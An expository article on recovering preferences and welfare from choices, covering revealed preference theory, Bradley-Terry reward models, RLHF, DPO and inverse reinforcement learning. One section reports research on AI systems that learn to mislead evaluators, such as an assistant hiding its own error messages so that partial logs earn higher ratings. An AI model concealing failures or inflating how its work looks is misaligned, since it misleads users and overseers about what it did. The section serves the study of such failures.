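# Recovering human utility and welfare from observed choices

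## From choices to welfare: the steps and the terms

Economists and developers of AI systems both try to work out what people want from what they choose. An economist who sees a commuter pay £4 for a toll road, when the free road takes half an hour longer, infers something about how much that commuter values half an hour. A developer who records which of two chatbot replies a person picks infers something about the replies that person wants. The result is usually a set of numbers, which economists call utilities and machine-learning researchers call rewards or scores. People then act on these numbers, so any mistake in the inference affects what they do. A government comparing road schemes adds up the gains and losses that travellers' choices imply, and an AI company trains its chatbot to produce replies with higher scores.

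The two practices have some common origins. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the AI method to a convergence of economics, philosophy and optimal control, the engineering theory of steering a system towards a target.

### Four steps

It takes four inferences to get from observing that a person chose an option to concluding that it does more good than the alternatives, and each rests on an assumption that does not come from the choices themselves.

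1. From choices to a preference order. Here the observer assumes that the person understood the options and picked what they preferred, and that a single ranking lies behind their choices on different occasions.
2. From the order to strength of preference, that is, how much more the person prefers one option to another. Here the observer assumes that some further feature of behaviour, such as the risks the person accepts or how regularly they pick the same option, varies with the size of the preference.
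3. From preference to the chooser's welfare, that is, how well the person's life goes for that person. Here the observer assumes that people want what is good for them and judge it well.
4. From one person's utility to a comparison with another's. Here the observer assumes a common scale on which one person's gain can offset another's loss.

In *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, Fumagalli quotes a short statement of the assumption about welfare, which is that the preferences of people who are good judges of what is good for them will be "reliable indicators" of their welfare.

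Not every use of choice data needs all four steps. A shop that wants to know which of two sandwiches a customer will buy can stop at the preference order. All four steps are needed when a government wants to know whether a road that helps commuters but disturbs the people living beside it does more good than harm.

### Preference, utility and welfare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to somebody and ranks one thing against another. Economists usually add that the ranking takes in everything the person cares about. In everyday speech, by contrast, "prefer" can mean "enjoy more" or simply "pick". Someone who enjoys cigarettes more than chewing gum, but would on balance rather have the gum for the sake of their lungs, prefers the gum in the economists' sense. A revealed preference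 is the ranking that an observer attributes to a person based on what they choose from the options open to them.

Two properties let an observer put numbers on such a ranking. Completeness means that, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. When both hold over a finite list of options, the observer can construct a utility function, which assigns each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers.

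Suppose Ann reads three chatbot replies and ranks A above B and B above C. The numbers 3, 2, 1 record her ranking, and so do 100, 2, 1. If the numbers are only meant to record her order, both sets work equally well, and they are called ordinal utilities. One may replace an ordinal utility u with f(u) for any strictly increasing function f, because such a function never changes which of two numbers is larger.

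Cardinal utility carries more information, because the sizes of the gaps count as well. On the scores 3, 2, 1, the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C. On 100, 2, 1 it is 98 times as large. As cardinal utilities, then, the two sets describe different people. The only changes that leave a cardinal utility equivalent to the original have the form

v = αu + γ, with α greater than 0,

where α changes the unit and γ moves the zero. Multiplying Ann's 3, 2, 1 by 10 and adding 20 gives 50, 40, 30, and the two gaps are still equal. Temperature works the same way in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ratios of gaps survive the change of scale but ratios of levels do not: A's score is three times C's in the original numbers and less than twice C's in the new ones, so neither ratio tells us anything about Ann.

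Economists once largely agreed that people choose in pursuit of pleasure, and they thought of utility as an amount of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vilfredo Pareto argued in the 1900s that nobody could measure these amounts accurately and that social scientists should use only how people rank their options. John Hicks and Roy Allen developed this approach further in 1934. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, reintroduced cardinal utility by deriving it from preferences rather than from amounts of pleasure. The von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) version uses a person's preferences between lotteries.

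A preference is a person's ranking of options, whereas welfare, or well-being, is how well that person's life goes for them. None of these numbers is therefore welfare by definition. Even when the numbers are cardinal, they do not allow interpersonal comparisons, which set one person's utility level, gain or loss against another's, as in "Ann is better off than Ben" or "Ann would gain more from this reply than Ben would lose".

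Ann's cardinal utilities for replies A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1, and Ben's are 1, 2 and 3, so every reply totals 4. If we multiply Ben's numbers by 10, which the rule for cardinal utility allows, the totals become 13, 22 and 31. C now has the highest total, though nothing about Ann or Ben has changed. To compare their gains and losses, an observer has to fix the ratio between their units, and to compare their levels of utility, the observer also has to align their zeros. Many economists have doubted that any evidence could determine the ratio or the zeros.

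### From labelled pairs to a score

AI developers turn human choices into numbers through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model, which scores an AI system's outputs, to human comparisons, and then train the system to score well. They use RLHF mainly for tasks with no answer key. A developer can check a sum or run a program against tests, but Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that no such check settles which of two poems is better.

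*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave what became a standard description of the procedure. The team, at OpenAI, started from GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote examples of good replies, which the team trained GPT-3 to imitate. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine replies. A ranking of four replies yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, each labeled with the better reply.

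Some labelling forms record how strongly a person prefers one reply to another. The form for Anthropic's early Claude models had an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other. But Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the reward model.

The labels conflict. The contractors who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A rule on which people always pick the reply with the higher score could not fit data like that, so developers need one that makes the higher score likelier to win without making it certain. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

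P(a over b) = σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here u(a) and u(b) are the utilities of the two options, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β is the noise scale, which governs how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. Ann's scores of 3 for reply A and 2 for reply B differ by 1. If β is 1, the probability that she picks A is σ(1), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that she picks A in roughly 73 comparisons out of 100. The figure rises to 88 if β is 2 and falls to 62 if β is 0.5. If β is 0, she is equally likely to pick either reply.

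Under this formula, the two sets of scores for Ann are no longer interchangeable, because the gaps between scores matter as well as their order. With β at 1, for example, scores of 100 and 2 imply that she would practically never pick B over A. Whether those gaps measure how much more Ann prefers A is a separate question.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the same formula as Boltzmann rationality, a model of "noisily rational" choice whose form comes from the Boltzmann distribution in physics. In the general version, a person picks each of any number of options with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's expected utility. With two options, this reduces to Bradley-Terry. With all three replies in front of her and β still at 1, Ann picks A about 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. She is still e (about 2.7) times as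 likely to pick A as B, as she was without C. The psychologist Duncan Luce made it an axiom of choice that adding further options doesn't change the odds between two others.

As β grows without limit, Ann becomes a perfect maximiser who always takes the best option. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) also allows negative values of β, which describe an "anti-rational" person who tends to pick the worse option.

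Choices between pairs do not determine β by themselves, because the formula contains only the product of β and the utility difference. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves each predicted probability unchanged. β is therefore not identifiable, meaning that it cannot be determined from such data, however much is collected. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β takes a separate reward function for calibration, and that the usual form of the model sets it to 1. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) observes that most developers also use one value for everybody. Some researchers give each person their own β, as in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025).

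Fitting the scores is a matter of maximum likelihood: the developer looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. If Ann compared A with B a hundred times and picked A 73 times, the best-fitting gap, with β at 1, would be ln(73/27), or just under 1. Developers seldom have a hundred judgements of the same pair. They train a neural network that takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a score, and for each labelled pair they compute the penalty

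−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where r is the network's score. If the network scores the chosen reply one point higher, the penalty is 0.31. If it scores the rejected reply one point higher, the penalty is 1.31. Training adjusts the network to bring the average penalty down, and the network can then score replies that no human has compared. Since adding a constant to every score changes no difference, the zero is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' own sample replies averaged 0.

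### From the score to a trained system

In the last stage the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more probable. The developer does not let it chase the score freely. What it maximises, on average over prompts x and replies y, is

r(x, y) − λ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot now gives to the reply and π₀(y|x) is the probability that it gave before this stage. If a reply has become ten times as probable as it was at the start, it pays a penalty of 2.3λ. The average of this log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the chatbot among the kinds of replies on which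 the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. (Papers on RLHF usually write β for the coefficient λ. It has nothing to do with the noise scale.)

A developer who runs this procedure can take all four steps without considering any of them. Treating a label as a preference is the step from choice to order, and training on the size of the score is the step to strength. Taking a higher-scoring reply to be better for the user is the step to welfare. Fitting one score to the judgements of 40 contractors is the remaining step, because it gives each contractor's preferences some weight relative to the others'.

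Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. They start from a known result: for any reward r, the chatbot that maximises the expression above is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Turned round, this gives the reward in terms of the chatbot:

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + λ log Z(x).

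Z(x) takes a great deal of computation, but it is the same for every reply to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. The developer can therefore write the probability of each human label in terms of the chatbot's probabilities and train the chatbot by maximum likelihood. Suppose that λ is 1 and training has doubled the probability of one reply and halved that of another. The implied reward gap is ln 4, and the implied chance that a person picks the first reply is 80%.

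Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as effective as the usual form of RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable to train. DPO still involves a reward, which the chatbot's own probabilities encode. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore group DPO with RLHF and with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from what people do. All three assume that a reward or utility function is a good model of human preferences.

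## What choices reveal about preferences

An observer can infer someone's preference order from their choices only if those choices all fit a single order. Economists have an exact test of this for purchases, which grew out of a short 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson. Samuelson disliked explaining what people buy by a utility that nobody could observe, so he proposed starting from the purchases and assuming only that they are consistent with one another.

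The shopper in this table violates his condition, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, if a person buys bundle A when they could have afforded bundle B, they never buy B when they could have afforded A.

| | Basket X: 1 apple, 2 loaves | Basket Y: 2 apples, 1 loaf | Shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: apple £1, loaf £2 | £5 | £4 | X |
| Week 2: apple £2, loaf £1 | £4 | £5 | Y |

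In week 1 the shopper paid £5 for X when Y cost £4. If they like having more of things, they must prefer X to Y, because they could have bought Y and spent the remaining £1 on extra food. By the same reasoning, their purchase in week 2 implies that they prefer Y to X. So no preference ranking in which more is better can explain both purchases.

### Afriat's theorem

The weak axiom compares two bundles at a time, so it misses longer cycles. Someone might buy A when they could have had B, B when they could have had C, and C when they could have had A. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) covers cycles of any length. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) defines it with two relations. A purchased bundle is revealed preferred to another if the other cost no more at the time, and strictly revealed preferred if the other cost less.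 GARP forbids any cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one is strict. It allows a cycle in which each bundle, when it was bought, cost exactly the same as the next, because the person may be indifferent among them.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some utility function that rises with the quantity of goods explains every purchase on a finite list if and only if the list satisfies GARP. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without the condition that utility rises with quantity, a function that gives every bundle the same number would explain any purchases.

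The proof includes a recipe for building the function. Write xᵗ for the bundle bought on occasion t and pᵗ for the prices at the time, so that pᵗ·x is what bundle x would have cost. When GARP holds, one can find a number uᵗ and a positive number λᵗ for each occasion such that

uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) for every pair of occasions s and t.

The utility of any bundle x is then the smallest value of uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ) over all occasions. A bundle that cost no more than xᵗ on occasion t has a utility of at most uᵗ, because λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ) is zero or negative. The inequalities guarantee that xᵗ itself has a utility of exactly uᵗ, so each purchase was the best the person could afford. A computer can easily find the numbers uᵗ and λᵗ by linear programming.

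The recipe also shows that purchases can leave a shopper's preference between two baskets undetermined. Suppose a second shopper faces the same prices but buys Y in week 1 and X in week 2, spending £4 each time. The other basket costs £5 each week, so this shopper never turns down a basket they could have afforded, and GARP holds. Let both λ values be 1 and both u values be 0. With a apples and b loaves, the utility function is the smaller of a + 2b − 4 and 2a + b − 4. It gives both baskets 0, so the shopper is indifferent between them. But the inequalities also hold if we raise either basket's u to 1 and leave the other at 0. Three utility functions therefore fit the same two purchases perfectly. One ranks the baskets equally, one ranks Y higher, and one ranks X higher, so they are not just relabellings of a single ordinal utility.

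Purchases at other prices could settle that comparison, but a finite list always leaves other comparisons open, and it only partly determines the shape of the utility function. If any utility function that rises with quantity explains the purchases, a concave one does too (roughly, one on which a person likes a mixture of two bundles at least as much as the worse of them). No finite set of purchases made at fixed prices can therefore refute concavity, so an economist who assumes it is going beyond the data.

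Samuelson set out to do without utility. By 1950, Hendrik Houthakker had shown that a strengthened version of the weak axiom was equivalent to maximising a utility function. Samuelson saw this equivalence as a vindication, but a later critic, Stanley Wong, saw it as a sign that the programme had failed, because it had restated the theory it was meant to replace.

### How consistent people are

GARP is an exact test, so a person can fail it by as little as a penny. Afriat therefore proposed an efficiency index to measure how badly someone fails. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, explains it as the share of each budget that counts when we decide what the person could have bought instead. If the share is e, a purchase of £5 reveals a preference only over bundles that cost £5e or less. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear.

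For the first shopper, the chosen basket cost £5 each week and the rejected one £4. At any e above 0.8, the reduced budget is more than £4 and the contradiction remains. At 0.8, it is exactly £4 and the shopper could be indifferent between the two baskets, so the index is 0.8. One can read this as the shopper wasting up to 20% of their money each week. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

Varian applied measures of this kind to 38 long-term patients at Central Islip State Hospital in New York, who earned tokens and spent them on goods such as cigarettes, milk and clothes. Over seven weeks, the experimenters halved and doubled prices. Twenty-nine patients satisfied GARP exactly, and the other nine had indices from 0.81 to 0.99. Varian counted this as evidence for the theory of utility maximisation.

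High scores mean little, however, when the budgets give a person few chances to contradict themselves. If someone's income rises every week while prices stay fixed, and they spend it all, they can't violate GARP whatever they buy. Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman used a harder test in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014). They gave 1,182 members of a Dutch household panel 25 budgets each to divide between two accounts, each with an equal chance of being the only one to pay out. The budget lines often crossed, so careless choices would usually violate GARP. The average index was 0.88. People with more education and income were more consistent, and an index one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth.

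That last finding is a correlation, and wealthier people may differ in other ways. In 2018, Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and colleagues published stronger evidence in *Science* that circumstances affect consistency. They followed up a randomised trial in Malawi in which some schoolgirls received support for their education, and found that those girls later made more consistent choices.

A single preference order fits most people's choices in these experiments roughly but not exactly. A low score may mean that the person chose carelessly, or only that their tastes changed between purchases. A high score does not rule out error, since a shopper who misreads every label in the same way could score 1.

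### From a consistent order to a preference

Even if someone's choices are perfectly consistent, an observer who calls the ranking those choices imply the person's preference is assuming that the person chose according to preference, saw the options as the observer describes them, and knew what each option would lead to. Critics have attacked all three assumptions.

*Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (Amartya Sen, 1973) challenges the assumption that people choose according to preference. Its main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both confess. Suppose each cares only about the length of his own sentence, yet both keep silent because they follow a rule against betrayal. An observer who infers preferences from their behaviour will conclude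 that they prefer silence, even though they are only acting as if they did.

An economist can answer that a preference includes everything the person cares about, loyalty included, so these prisoners do prefer silence. That preserves the inference from choice to preference, but it broadens the notion of preference so much that it may have little to do with the chooser's own welfare. Sen also doubted that the axioms rested on observed behaviour. He thought economists had checked few actual choices against them and accepted them because they seemed reasonable for a person who has preferences. He saw no reason to ignore the obvious alternative of asking people what they want.

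Sen later gave the standard examples of choices that depend on the menu. A dinner guest passes up the last apple in the bowl because taking it would be rude, but takes one when there are two. If the options are described as "an apple" and "nothing", the guest chose nothing over an apple and then an apple over nothing, which violates the weak axiom. In another example, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would go home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because they would learn something about the acquaintance from the extra option.

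Nobody thinks these people are confused. The natural way to remove the contradiction is to describe the options more finely, so that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples count as different options. But this would also remove the contradiction in the table, since the shopper's X could be "X when bread is expensive" in week 1 and "X when bread is cheap" in week 2. If every difference between two occasions makes a different option, no choices ever conflict and the axioms rule nothing out. Someone therefore has to decide, on grounds other than the choices themselves, which differences a person could reasonably care about.

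In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) and earlier work, Daniel Hausman objects that a choice reveals a preference only given what the chooser believes. Romeo could have had a life with Juliet, but he drinks poison because he thinks she is dead. It would be absurd to conclude that he prefers dying to a life with her. If his beliefs were different, the same act would fit different preferences. Hausman adds that economists routinely attribute to people preferences among things they can't choose between, such as the outcomes of a game in which each player controls only their own move.

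An observer can also try to infer beliefs from choices, such as the odds at which someone will bet. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to derive both beliefs and utilities from a sufficiently rich set of choices. But his method still requires an assumption about the person's mind, that a prize is worth the same to them however the world turns out. If someone values an umbrella more when it rains, a bet that pays in umbrellas will mislead the observer about how likely they think rain is.

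### Preference as a summary of choice

Some economists and philosophers would say that these objections assume too much about what a preference is. If "Ann prefers A to B" merely summarises a pattern in what Ann chooses, there is no hidden ranking for the observer to get wrong. Johanna Thoma defends a version of this view in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021). She concedes Hausman's point that the economist must describe the options as the chooser sees them, and so must say something about the chooser's beliefs. Romeo, for example, chose death over what he believed would be a life without Juliet. But Thoma argues that this appeal to beliefs affects only how the options are described. On her view, a preference can still be a fact about behaviour, and economists can stay neutral about the psychology that produces it.

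This seems a good defence of much of what economists do. Someone forecasting how a tax will change sugar sales needs a stable pattern of choice, but need not know whether habit, pleasure or duty explains it.

This defence has drawbacks, though. If Ann's preference for A is just her tendency to choose A, it cannot explain why she chooses A, except in the weak sense that each choice fits the pattern of the others. It is also hard to say that Ann chose something she did not prefer, so the observer loses one way of describing a mistake. Nor does her preference still support conclusions about her welfare, since a record of what she picks includes no judgement that A is better for her. An economist who adopts Thoma's view for forecasting would need a further argument before using the same preferences to decide whether the tax makes Ann better off.

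AI developers are in a similar position. They train systems to produce whatever a reward model scores highly, so it matters a great deal whether people clicked on a reply for qualities it had or for qualities they only thought it had. If the reward model only had to predict which reply people will click, developers could treat preference as a summary of clicks.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

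Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned the problem about belief into mathematics. They consider an evaluator who compares two runs of an AI system but sees only part of each, such as a log file. They keep the Bradley-Terry formula but replace the value of each run with the value that the evaluator expects:

P(o over o′) = σ(β(E(o) − E(o′))).

Here o and o′ are what the evaluator sees, and E(o) is the average value of everything that might have happened, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each possibility is after seeing o.

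Lang and colleagues' main example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress its own error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that a failed installation is worth −5 to the user, a failure that the assistant conceals is worth −6, and no attempt is worth 0. The evaluator sees a log that does not mention the installation, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant concealed a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. The expected value is −0.6, which is higher than the −5 for a log that shows the error, so the evaluator rewards concealment without wanting it. They would prefer the log with the error only if they thought concealment was more than 83% likely. Lang and colleagues trained agents in a small simulation with a simulated evaluator, and the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them at the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

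Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation produces no message, and the assistant can switch on long, detailed logs that the user would rather not read. If the evaluator takes silence to mean that the assistant skipped the job, training favours the long logs. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the system gives up real value to avoid being underrated. They call the opposite failure deceptive inflation, in which the system looks better by increasing how much the evaluator overrates it. They prove that at least one of these failures must occur when three conditions hold: what the evaluator sees is fully determined by what happened, RLHF leads to a system that is not truly the best, and the truly best system does not look best to the evaluator. The argument also covers DPO, because DPO fits the same judgements.

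Finding out what the evaluator believes and correcting for it sometimes works. Building those beliefs into the fitting produced optimal behaviour in three of four test cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of the successes to luck. In other cases no correction can work. When the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. If the evaluator thinks these two possibilities are equally likely, their choices determine only the average value of the two. Values of 10 and 10 have the same average as 0 and 20, so both pairs predict exactly the same feedback, however much of it the developer collects. The second pair could reward the assistant for switching the messages off.

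Hausman's point therefore applies here. We cannot infer the values from the choices without knowing the evaluator's beliefs, and even knowing those beliefs may not be enough.

Writing down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events is also impractical. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) suggest a simpler description, in which the evaluator thinks in terms of a limited number of features and values each one separately. They cite a 2017 experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew that these people believed the ball had been grasped could attribute their approval to grasping, which is what they wanted.

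Lang and Forré prove that the evaluator's values can be recovered if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough from one observation to the next to separate the features that matter. If someone always thinks a program is exactly as readable as it is correct, we can't tell from their ratings how much they value either quality alone. This work is theoretical, and Lang and Forré leave building such a model of a real evaluator to later research.

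Some experimental evidence suggests that the problem affects real people. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant, one on ratings given straight after the conversation and the other on ratings given after a simulation of what happened next. A larger language model supplied both sets of ratings. The researchers then recruited 200 people, told each what a product had to have (8K resolution, say) and let them question one of the assistants before deciding whether to buy. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again.

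| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People initially rated the two assistants nearly the same, and the large gap appeared only when they found out what they had bought. Liang and colleagues could measure true utility because they had assigned the buyers' requirements. A purchase that missed the requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored higher the closer it was to the lowest suitable price. A developer watching real customers doesn't know their requirements, and would see two assistants with nearly the same rating.

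Another well-known result is in dispute. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an AI system's answers were right. After the system was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 on programming tasks. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code, which they think made the training unrealistic and could account for much of the effect. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but the 2024 figures are poor evidence of how large the effect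 is.

### Past choices against written instructions

Sen suggested that we might simply ask people what they want. Whether to do so is now a practical question because people delegate decisions to AI agents. A person can give an agent a record of past choices or a written description of what they like. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two with money at stake.

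The researchers recruited US adults online and analysed results from 267 of them. Each participant chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs. Some pairs were easy, some were hard, and some were of a kind that often leads people to depart from expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. With their choices still in view, participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. Finally, they made their own choices in 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agents. Two agents, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, tried to predict the new choices. One was given only the participant's 13 earlier choices, and the other only the instructions. Participants had a reason to write useful instructions because their bonuses could depend on the agents' decisions.

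The agent with past choices was right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the agent with written instructions and 65% for an agent with no information about the participant. The difference between the first two is small but statistically significant. Just two past choices, from the harder kinds of question, were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions.

Thirteen choices cannot determine a preference, as Ellis and Huang acknowledge, so any prediction from them must also rely on something else. A standard economic model, which assumes expected utility with a particular one-parameter formula for attitudes to risk, predicted correctly 75% of the time. Its formula narrows down the many preference orders that would fit the choices. It is harder to say what narrows them down inside the AI agent, but the agent's predictions agreed with the model's in 80% of cases.

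Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions from a participant's 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73%, no longer significantly different from using the choices directly. Its instructions were over six times as long as the participants' own. This is good evidence that text can carry the information, but weaker evidence about what people could say for themselves, because Claude was restating the choice data. Instructions that GPT-5.4 wrote in the same way did no better than the participants'.

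When scoring the instructions, the researchers treated the later choices as the truth, so a participant who accurately described what they wanted but then made a mistake when choosing would appear to have given wrong instructions. Ellis and Huang note that when people's choices and statements diverge, for instance because people give too much weight to the present, it becomes unclear what an agent should match.

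The agent given a participant's past choices did better for 46% of participants, the agent given instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Past choices had the largest advantage for participants whose choices departed most often from expected utility theory, while the two agents did about equally well for those with no departures. Each departure, up to the maximum of four, was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for the agent with instructions and 2.6 for the agent with past choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that participants with more departures have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe.

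Participants were poor judges of which method suited them. When asked to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance. When an agent has both kinds of information, the two often favor different lotteries. In such cases, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%, so the weight given to a person's instructions relative to their record depends partly on the model.

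## Telling preferences apart from mistakes

Maria smokes most evenings and says that she wants to quit. She may prefer to smoke and not mean what she says, or she may prefer to quit and keep failing. A friend who shops for her and wants to buy what she prefers has to judge whether her smoking is a mistake before buying cigarettes. AI researchers have worked out how far observation can settle questions like this.

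### Inverse reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The observer knows the environment's possible states, the actions open to the person in each state, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The observer also sees the person's policy, meaning what they do in each state, and tries to find a reward function that would explain it. A reward function gives a number to each step. Later rewards usually count for less, so a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The discounted total is the return.

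Many rewards fit any given policy. Ng and Russell suggested choosing one that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest possible margin. For Maria, this rule would pick a reward that makes smoking far better than abstaining, although nothing she did showed how strongly she felt.

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that whether a wrong reward does harm depends on how it is used. A developer who wants a robot to copy a skilled driver can use any reward that produces the right driving, but someone who wants to know what the driver is trying to achieve needs the driver's own reward.

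### What more observation can settle

Part of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying every state's reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes which behaviour is best in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Cardinal utility allows the same changes of unit and zero. As a special case, a reward that is equal in every state makes all behaviour equally good, so no observation can rule it out.

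Other ambiguity arises because the observer has seen the person in too few environments. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent on a grid that always takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or square y is rewarding too, but less so. The observer can find out by building walls that lengthen the path to x. Suppose the agent then heads for y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. If the discount factor γ is 0.8 and the agent collects a square's reward on every step it stays there, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of what x is worth.

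An experimenter who could build any environment would need few of them. Amin and Singh's method first finds the best and worst states by letting the agent choose between pairs, which halves the number of candidates each time. Then, in every other state, it offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. The odds at which the agent switches show where that state's value lies between those two. With 100 states and a precision of 1%, this takes about 21 environments: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven to adjust the odds, since one environment can test all the states at once. Using only one environment can leave large errors. In simulations on a grid of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing, the best method that used only one maze still got the value of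 some square wrong by more than 5.

All this assumes that the agent always acts optimally. Maria's friend could also experiment by moving the cigarettes to a shop ten minutes away, then half an hour away. The longest walk Maria will take shows how much a cigarette is worth to her if she never makes mistakes, but it may only show how strong her craving is if she is struggling against one. The friend could not find out which is true by testing her in more environments.

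### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made this difficulty precise. They treat a person's behaviour as the output of a planner applied to a reward:

p(R) = π.

Here R is the reward, π is the policy, and the planner p is whatever turns R into π, including all of the person's reasoning, biases and lapses. Even an observer who knows π perfectly, and so has no shortage of data, must still work out both p and R from their combined result.

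Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. For any policy π, there is a planner p that outputs π whatever reward it receives, so p(R) = π for every reward R.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs, which fit any behaviour without explaining it. The table applies them to Maria and adds two pairs that people would find more believable.

| Planner | Reward | What Maria wants |
|---|---|---|
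| Indifferent: acts the same way whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Exactly what she does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | To do anything except what she does |
| Plans sensibly but gives in to cravings | Health counts for more than the pleasure of smoking | To quit |
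| Plans well | The pleasure of smoking counts for more than health | To smoke |

Her remark about quitting is also behavior, and all five pairs predict the same remark and the same smoking, so we can't use the remark to choose between them. On the greedy account, saying that she wants to quit earns her a reward of 1, and so does lighting up ten minutes later. On the last account, she says it to please her friends.

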